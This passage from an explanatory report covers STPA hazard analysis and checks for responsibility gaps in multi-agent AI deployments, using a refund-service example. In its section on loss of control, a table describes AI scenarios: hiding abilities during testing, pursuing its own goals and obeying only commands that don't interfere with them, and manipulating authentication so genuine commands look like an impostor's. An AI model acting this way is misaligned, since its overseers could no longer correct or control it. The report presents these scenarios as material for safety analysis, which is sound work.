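Google's analyses take little time partly because its teams seldom finish them. Klein says they usually stop after about 20% of a full STPA because they have already found so much to fix. In the road-closure case, they analysed about 20% of the control structure, and at the same rate the whole analysis would have taken about 135 hours. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways they could occur and how much they would cost to prevent, because probabilities are hard to estimate. Snover, another Google engineer, contrasts this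 with the stricter approach taught at MIT for systems such as nuclear plants, where engineers are expected to deal with every scenario.

### Why training was difficult

According to Holthaus, a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and useful analysis is possible with fewer. While drawing one with four boxes, engineers noticed that one controller lacked information it needed from another. A data flow diagram can easily have more than 30 boxes, and its arrows do not distinguish commands from feedback.

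Choosing what to put in those few boxes is difficult. Holthaus says the right level of abstraction is a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. In the first course on control structures, the seven participants each brought an unrelated system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

Google later offered a three-day workshop covering all four steps. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since tried short introductory talks to attract more committed people, and recorded lessons with homework so that engineers start analysing their own system during the course.

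Holthaus still expects an STPA expert to join each analysis after the engineers have started it. A company without such an expert might therefore spend more time than Google or find less. All these accounts come from Google employees who want others to adopt STPA. They describe problems with the training openly but include no example of an analysis that took weeks and found little.

### Applying STPA to loss of control over AI

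Two recent studies apply STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider people controlling a system that contains an AI while it is in use. They go round the control loop and ask how the AI's characteristics could make each part fail. The table gives one of their scenarios for each part:

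| Part of the control loop | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | People see that they should shut the AI down but do not, because their organisation depends on it |
| Process model | People underestimate the AI's abilities, perhaps because it concealed them during testing |
| Controlled process | The AI pursues goals of its own and obeys only commands that do not interfere with them |
| Delivery of commands | The AI manipulates the authentication system so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor |

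The result is a list of prompts that an analyst can use in the fourth step of STPA. Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to apply and many of its prompts relevant. But they did not compare it with another method, and many of the dangers, such as deception and misaligned goals, were already familiar to AI safety researchers. The example therefore shows that STPA can organise known concerns, but is weaker evidence that it can reveal new ones.

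Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA could be useful even for an AI too capable for anyone to control, because the analysis might show designers that they couldn't control it in time for them not to build it. They leave open whether their framework would work for such advanced systems.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a more detailed case, the coding agent inside a generic AI company. Besides the duties without a named owner, they found that published frameworks named someone who could expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict it before one.

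The control diagram in the STPA part of the study places three controllers above the company's code: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is the safety team stopping the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team might stop it late because an internal procedure delayed them after they noticed the danger, or because the warning reached them late.

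They also used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for ways ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm. For example, even a careful reviewer with plenty of time who reads the agent's explanation together with its code may only check whether the two match, without judging the code independently. Another danger is that the company upgrades the agent overnight but leaves its monitoring adjusted to the old model.

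Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not have produced these findings. Their argument is convincing, because testing a model cannot show who has the authority to pause it. But an ordinary audit of the company might have found some of the same gaps, and Carlucci and colleagues did not compare their methods with one.

They had no data from inside a company, so they could not show that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they chose not to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. Unlike the researchers who analysed the calendar agent, they did not test their proposed constraints on a formal model.

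The two studies provide little evidence about groups of AI agents. Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with no single controller and interactions between agents, the cases where responsibility voids are most likely to matter. Carlucci and colleagues' control structure has one box for the coding agent. The studies also share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they are not fully independent evidence that STPA suits AI.

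### Language models as assistants

Much of STPA is repetitive, and researchers have begun to use language models for some of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to draft loss scenarios for each unsafe action and another to sort them into groups. They warn that relying on the models can skew which scenarios analysts consider and does not guarantee a complete list.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates four empty entries for every command of every controller, one for each type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

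The method guarantees complete coverage only of the commands listed in the control structure. For the two purchasing agents with a shared spending cap, the control structure has three commands, one for the manager and one for each agent, so the tool would create 12 entries. If agent B's company card is missing from the control structure, the tool will still fill in all 12 entries, but none will cover the card. Somebody who knows the system still has to check the control structure.

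Tetteh and colleagues also used STPA to analyse tools of this kind. The controllers include the language model, the program that checks its output and the engineer in charge. They found hazards such as a report going out with unresolved errors, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and results that nobody can trace to a particular version of a model. From these hazards they derived eight rules for operating the tool. Under one rule, the tool blocks distribution of a report with unresolved errors unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. Another 21 rules, including a ban on invented safety standards, govern the content of the analysis.

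They tested the 21 content rules on a set of 20 adversarial prompts, which they had not used to write the rules. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. In another test, pairs of language models analysed the tool's own design, and a program checked which of the rules appeared in their results:

| Models | Content rules recovered | Operating rules recovered |
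|---|---|---|
| Stronger pair | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| Weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The quality of the model clearly matters, but the program checked only for certain wording, so a model could get credit for mentioning a rule without applying it well. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

When they compared different models' analyses, agreement was difficult to measure. The first version of the tool reported complete disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching items by shared words was better, but still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. The same problem arises in studies of human analysts whenever people describe hazards in their own words.

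The main results concern the tool's rules and consistency, not whether it finds the hazards an experienced analyst would. So far, the evidence supports using language models to list possibilities for people to check, but gives little reason to let them replace the analyst.

### Can a list of hazards ever be complete?

The main criticism of STPA is that nobody can show that its list of hazards is complete. Klein and colleagues promise a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss" in their slides. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list. Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for the four types of unsafe action, not for the losses, controllers, commands and circumstances that analysts have to think of first.

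Defenders of STPA can reply that every other method has the same limitation, so methods should be compared by how many important hazards they find for the same effort. Google's engineers found seven flaws in the road-closure program after examining a fifth of its control structure, and fixing those flaws was worthwhile even if the engineers missed others. STPA also links each scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can notice some of what the analysts left out.

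The reply is convincing when a company uses STPA to find problems to fix. It is less convincing when the company treats a finished analysis as evidence that a system is safe to deploy, because a long list of hazards does not show how many are missing.

Two independent analyses can give a rough estimate of that number. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones are in a second catch. If one team of analysts finds 40 hazards, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. Together the teams have found 70 different hazards, so about 30 remain unfound.

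This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same obscure hazards, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Teams that start from the same control structure are likely to miss the same hazards, and so are two runs of the same language model. Close agreement between such teams or runs would be weak evidence that few hazards remain.

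## What would make a void check usable for a deployment of many AI agents?

Engineers could use a void check on a real deployment if they limited it to the few decisions in which several parties have a say and had a way to notice when its result went out of date. STPA can help with both, because it identifies those decisions and produces a list of assumptions to monitor. A proposed sequence of six steps would combine the two methods. Engineers have used most of the steps separately, but nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on a deployment of AI agents.

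| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name a few losses, including failure to do the useful work | Practice: the start of any STPA |
| 2. Draw a small control structure that includes the people and firms involved | Practice: STPA, including at Google |
| 3. List each responsibility with its holder, authority, commands and feedback | Practice at NASA; for AI, only studies on paper |
| 4. Run a formal check where authority is shared or sequential | Untested for voids; the search of the calendar agent comes closest |
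| 5. Turn each void into a short story that engineers can judge | Practice for STPA scenarios; untested for voids |
| 6. Record the assumptions and an owner for each | Practice in aviation and water treatment; untested for void checks |

### Losses and controllers

An online clothing shop handles refunds with four AI agents and one human supervisor. The intake agent reads customers' messages and opens claims, and the returns agent records which goods have come back. The screening agent then clears or rejects each claim. The payments agent pays cleared claims, but the supervisor must first approve any refund over $200.

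The shop names three losses: paying an invalid claim, paying a valid claim twice, and leaving a valid claim unpaid after ten days. The last is a failure to do the useful work, which a team thinking about danger can easily forget. An exercise in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) lists four hazards for an online service: it is unreachable, slow, inaccurate, or open to people who should not see its data. None of these covers an engineer who rolls back a version that was working well. For that case, the exercise's model answer adds a fifth hazard, falling behind on releases, with a question mark beside it.

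If the list of losses omits failure to do the useful work, the damage is greater in a void check. When paying an invalid claim is the only loss listed, a shop can avoid it by refusing every claim, so anyone who can refuse claims counts as able to prevent the harm.

The control structure has nine controllers: the four agents, the supervisor, an operations manager, and three firms. A payment company moves the money, a carrier scans the parcels, and a supplier provides the model that all the agents run on. The firms belong in the diagram because the shop depends on them but doesn't manage them. For example, one update from the model supplier could change how every agent behaves.

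### The responsibility table

After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA set up a technical authority independent of its programme managers. Leveson describes how a group at MIT matched each safety requirement to whoever had to meet it. The group found that engineers could raise technical concerns only through officials called warrant holders, so they had no way to raise a concern about a warrant holder. Nobody was responsible under NASA's plans for making sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions.

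For the refund service, the completed table looks like this:

| Responsibility | Holder | Authority | Commands | Feedback | Supervisor's time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a claim for each request and report the result | Intake agent | All requests | Open claim, send message | Customers' messages, claim status | – |
| Record returned goods | Returns agent | All returns | Mark as returned | Carrier's scans | – |
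| Clear valid claims and reject the rest | Screening agent | All claims; a rejection closes the claim | Clear, reject | Order, return record | – |
| Approve valid refunds over $200 | Supervisor | Cleared claims only | Approve, decline | Claim file | 90 refunds × 4 minutes = 6 hours |
| Answer customers who ask for a person | Supervisor | Can explain a decision but not change it | Send message | Customer's message, claim file | 25 messages × 6 minutes = 2.5 hours |
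| Pay each refund that has passed, once | Payments agent | Cleared claims up to $200; approved claims above | Pay, hold | Claim status, payment confirmations | – |
| Set limits; pause the service if payments go wrong | Operations manager | Whole service | Change limit, pause | Daily totals | – |
| Transfer the money | Payment company | Payments the shop orders | Transfer, refuse | Banks' responses | – |
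| Scan each parcel under the right order | Carrier | Parcels it carries | Scan | Parcel label | – |
| Supply a model that works as tested | Model supplier | The model, not the shop's instructions | Release update | Shop's error reports | – |

Every duty has a holder, and either of the supervisor's two duties would fit into a seven-hour day, but together they take eight and a half hours. If the supervisor answers the messages first, they have time to study only 67 of the 90 refunds. The other 23 are in what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum, because the supervisor has authority over them but lacks the capacity to understand them.

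This problem shows up only in the table. A formal check of one claim would miss it, as with the overloaded code reviewer. Even a check of a whole day's refunds would miss it if the check left out the messages, so an engineer has to add up everything one person does.

The column for time is an addition to the usual STPA lists, and the 2007 Scottish elections show why it is useful. *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009) describes how machines counted the paper ballots for the first time. Returning officers still had to rule on doubtful ballots, so their formal duties looked much the same. But folded ballots produced stray lines that confused the scanners, and the council staff who handled the easier cases could see only part of each ballot. Far more cases reached the returning officers, which slowed many of the counts. Lock and colleagues believe that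 a model of responsibilities would have exposed many of the problems beforehand, though they made this argument after the election, when they already knew what had gone wrong.

### One place for a formal check

An outcome needs a formal check if it bears on a loss and more than one controller's commands can affect it. In the shop, the payment of a claim meets both conditions. Messages to customers don't need a formal check because none of the three losses depends on them, even though the intake agent and the supervisor both send them. Paying a claim twice is a loss, but it doesn't need a formal check either because only the payments agent can do it. Limiting the check to outcomes that meet both conditions avoids most of the computing time that checking the whole service could take.

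For a refund over $200, let s, h and p mean that the screening agent clears the claim, the supervisor approves it and the payments agent pays it, in that order. If the claim is invalid, the constraint is ¬(s ∧ h ∧ p). Any of the three could have stopped it, so there is no void. If the claim is valid, the constraint is s ∧ h ∧ p, and the result is very different:

| What happens to the valid claim | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible at a higher order |
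|---|---|---|
| The screening agent rejects it | nobody | screening agent, third order |
| The screening agent clears it, but the supervisor declines it | nobody | supervisor, second order |
| Both let it through, but the payments agent holds it | payments agent | – |

Formally, there is a responsibility void whenever a valid claim stops before reaching the payments agent. More approvals would add more voids, because a valid claim can stop at n points in a chain of n approvals, and somebody is counterfactually responsible only when it stops at the last.

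The model assumes that everyone knows whether the claim is valid. This assumption is generous, but it does not weaken the finding, because removing that knowledge cannot give any agent the power to rescue a claim. The good result for invalid claims is less secure, because under Naumov and Tao's stricter definition it depends on who can recognise that a claim is invalid.

A careful reader might have found this void without a formula, since the table states that a rejection closes the claim and that the supervisor handles only cleared claims. In a service this small, the check mainly guards against someone missing a void. It should help more where several limits and approvals interact and there are too many combinations to check by eye, but no one has measured how much more.

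Choosing what to check is the weakest part of the step. An engineer who relies on the agents' written instructions will miss commands that an agent can give but isn't supposed to, so the list of commands should come from the permissions the system grants. The step also suits narrow agents better than general-purpose ones. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with one narrow task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. An agent that can browse the web and run any program has no short list of commands to put in the table.

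### From a formula to a story

An engineer who reads that "nobody is responsible when s = 0" cannot tell whether to worry. A short account of one case is easier to judge:

> A customer returns a $340 coat. The carrier scans the parcel under another order number, so the returns agent never marks the coat as returned. The screening agent finds no record of a return and rejects the claim, which closes it. The customer asks for a person, and the supervisor finds the coat in the warehouse but has no command to reopen the claim.

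Thomas and colleagues teach engineers to build such stories in two stages. The engineers first write a bare scenario, such as "the screening agent rejects a valid claim because its information is wrong", and then ask why that might happen. A scenario in which the agent rejects the claim despite having the right information leads to different stories. For example, the agent's instructions might treat a late return as no return.

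Engineers can also use the story to look up how many parcels the carrier scanned wrongly last year and how many customers complained about rejected claims. If they find only three cases, the shop may decide to accept the void. The formula can't settle this because it covers what could happen, not how often.

The shop could write up the finding as a "risk clause", a format from Lock and colleagues. The clause states the duty or resource concerned, the kind of deviation, the conditions that could produce it, the consequences, a recommended action, and a rating of low, medium or high that combines probability with severity. The kind of deviation is one of six keywords: early, late, never, incapable, insufficient or impaired. The coat counts as "never", and approving a refund request without reading it counts as "impaired".

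### Why a passed check expires

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that most major accidents follow a slow drift, in which people relax safeguards because of conflicting goals. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, the Union Carbide plant was losing money. Staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the toxic chemical cool, and somebody raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. An audit two years earlier had reported many of the plant's faults, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

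The refund service could drift in a similar way. The operations manager might see a queue of unread claims and raise the approval limit from $200 to $500. That would clear the queue, but it would also remove the evidence that the supervisor was overloaded.

The evidence for drift comes mostly from accident investigations. Leveson concedes that the warning signs may be recognisable only in hindsight, and we don't know how many organisations drift just as far without an accident. But even if drift doesn't explain accidents, a void check can go out of date when the system changes, because the check's result holds only for the system it describes.

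Leveson therefore adds a last task to STPA, in which analysts work out how each control could weaken over time and plan audits to detect this. For example, if a warning light shows that a machine is live, auditors should check whether operators still know what the light means and can still see it, since someone may have put a cabinet in front of it.

### Indicators based on assumptions

A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Leveson proposes deriving these indicators from the assumptions behind a particular design, an idea that the RAND Corporation developed for US Army planning. An indicator then shows that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Many companies instead hope that a few general indicators, such as a maintenance backlog, will suit any plant.

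For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS had to work for aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that no airliner would fly faster than 600. If a faster airliner enters service, engineers have to review every calculation that depends on that assumption.

Assumptions about people need the same attention, because they are easy to neglect when nobody is responsible for checking them. According to Leveson and Thomas, the safe use of TCAS depended on three assumptions that did not hold at Überlingen: two air traffic controllers would be on duty, pilots would follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and airlines would train them to do so. Nobody had checked what pilots did when the orders conflicted. The airline had not been giving the necessary training for a long time, and apparently either nobody was assigned to check this or whoever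 was assigned did not do it.

Leveson and Thomas recommend recording four things for each indicator: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. With owners added, the refund service might have these entries:

| Assumption | Owner | Record that would show it has failed | When to check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the payments agent can pay refunds | Finance manager | A refund on the payment company's statement that is missing from the agent's log | Daily | Pause refunds; repeat steps 3 and 4 |
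| The supervisor approves refunds over $200 before payment | Finance manager | A payment with no approval, or with a later one | At each payment | Hold all large refunds |
| The supervisor has four minutes for each large refund | Internal auditor | Files open for under four minutes, or a growing queue | Weekly | Bring in a second person |
| The screening agent seldom rejects valid claims | Customer service manager | Complaints that prove right, or refunds that customers' banks force through | Weekly | Have a person reread a sample of rejections |
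| The table lists everything that can issue commands | Platform engineer | An access key that belongs to nobody in the table | At each new key | Block the key until its holder has a row |

The entry about the supervisor's time will be useful only once the shop has dealt with its current overload. An auditor owns the entry because the operations manager, who sets the limits, also wants a short queue. Leveson and Thomas suggest giving such monitoring to people outside the project for this reason. They also advise deciding in advance how to respond to a warning, since people under pressure tend to explain it away.

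A rise or fall in the supervisor's review time is a bad sign. When reviews at NASA's technical authority took longer, the danger was that engineers would start to work around them. Very short reviews suggest that the supervisor has stopped reading.

At least some of the records must come from outside the agents. The payment company's statement, unlike the payments agent's log, can show a refund that another agent paid. Each entry also needs the version of the model, the instructions and the tools in use at the time. Tetteh and colleagues analysed their own AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards that included unlogged model calls and governing rules that changed between runs. A refund service with the same gaps could not show which version of the screening agent had rejected a claim.

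Leveson would choose which assumptions need an indicator by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the life of the system, rather than by estimating the probability of failure. Such estimates have a poor record for new technology. Boeing estimated that the 787's batteries would have one incident in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. However, a team that considers every conceivable failure can end up with an unmanageably long list. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict it. An analysis of its new technical authority identified 250 risks, most of which needed no continual measurement because the design or a contingency plan dealt with them.

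In the best trial of the idea, Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs at a drinking-water plant. They found 43, six of which the plant already used, and its managers adopted 14 for their safety system. The trial shows that the method can find signs managers consider useful, but not that the signs prevent accidents. Leveson calls the evidence from TCAS anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

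### When to repeat the check

The shop can list foreseeable changes in advance as triggers for review, which Leveson calls signposts. Not all of them require a full repeat of the check. The result of a void check still holds if an agent's preferences among its actions change, but not if there is a change in the agents, their possible actions, the order in which they act, what they can see, or the constraint.

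| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An agent receives a new tool or permission | Its row in the table and every formal check that the tool could affect |
| An agent creates another agent | The control structure; also the table and formal checks if the new agent can issue commands |
| The supplier updates the model, or the shop rewrites its instructions | Stories and assumptions; also the formal check if tests reveal new ways to use a tool |
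| The approval limit changes, or claims increase sharply | The table, above all the supervisor's time; also the formal check if different people now approve |
| A data feed becomes slower or less reliable | Formal checks that depend on who sees what |
| A manager leaves, or a firm changes its terms | The rows and assumptions that name them |
| A loss or near miss occurs, or an indicator shows a failed assumption | The steps that should have caught it |

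Giving one agent a new tool can have effects elsewhere in the system. Suppose the shop lets the intake agent refund up to $20 immediately. Until then, the payments agent alone determined whether a claim was paid twice. Now both agents can pay a small claim, and neither can see the other's payment until the payment company's confirmation arrives the next morning. This creates the same void as in the earlier example of two refund agents. The old check did not reveal this void because only one agent could pay at the time.

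A model update is harder to classify. It might only make the screening agent more accurate, but a more capable model might also use an old tool in a new way, such as editing a claim's status directly. The agent's permissions would be the same, but the formal model's list of actions would be wrong. This is one form of a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, a mismatch between safeguards and a model's real abilities.

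When agents create hundreds of helper agents a day, nobody can redo the analysis by hand for each one. A helper that inherits the screening agent's power to reject claims is a new controller and needs its own row, whereas one that only describes photographs of damaged goods is a source of feedback. The shop could analyse each type of helper once, with fixed permissions, and repeat the check only when an agent creates a new type. This shortcut is also untested, and it fails if many individually harmless helpers can do harm together.

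Incidents should prompt a new check even when the design hasn't changed. During the space shuttle's development, NASA engineers identified that foam could damage its heat protection. According to Leveson, the agency's standard called for revisiting a hazard only when the design was new or had changed. Foam came off in flight for years before it destroyed *Columbia*, but NASA had no process for updating the hazard analysis when this happened.

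The more events an organization lists as reasons to repeat the check, the more tempted its managers will be to skip a repeat. Recording the assumptions each result depends on reduces the work, because an engineer can then see which results a change affects and recheck only those.

### Signs of a paper exercise

A reviewer can begin with the losses. If all of them concern things the agents must not do, a finding of "no voids" means little. The reviewer can then compare the version of the service in the report with the version now running.

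The reviewer can also check the table against a test copy of the shop, for example by logging in with the intake agent's access key and trying to send a refund. If the refund goes through and the table does not list that command, the engineers probably copied the table from the agents' instructions.

The formal check itself needs testing, and cases with known answers are a good start. Jiang and Naumov work out by hand that the clemency procedure has a void and the yellow-light collision does not. A harder test is to plant a fault without telling the checkers, for instance by cutting off an agent's view of payments in the model's description. If the verdict should change but doesn't, either the program is faulty or nobody actually ran it.

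Auditors should talk to the listed owner of each assumption, because a document can hide the fact that the owner has never heard of the indicator. The owner should be able to say when they last checked the assumption and what they found. Leveson warns that staff may change their behaviour just before an audit and change it back afterwards, and that outside auditors may go easy on a company that could hire them again. She suggests instead an audit team that includes people from the process under review and experts from elsewhere in the organisation. The team discusses problems on the spot, and nobody is punished for what it finds.

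Finally, the reviewer should check what happened to earlier findings. A company may reasonably accept a void, but it needs to record why, who accepted it and when to review the decision. By the time *Columbia* was lost, NASA was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical ways for the shuttle to fail, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. A refund service will have far fewer accepted voids, so a reviewer can check every one to see whether the reason still applies.
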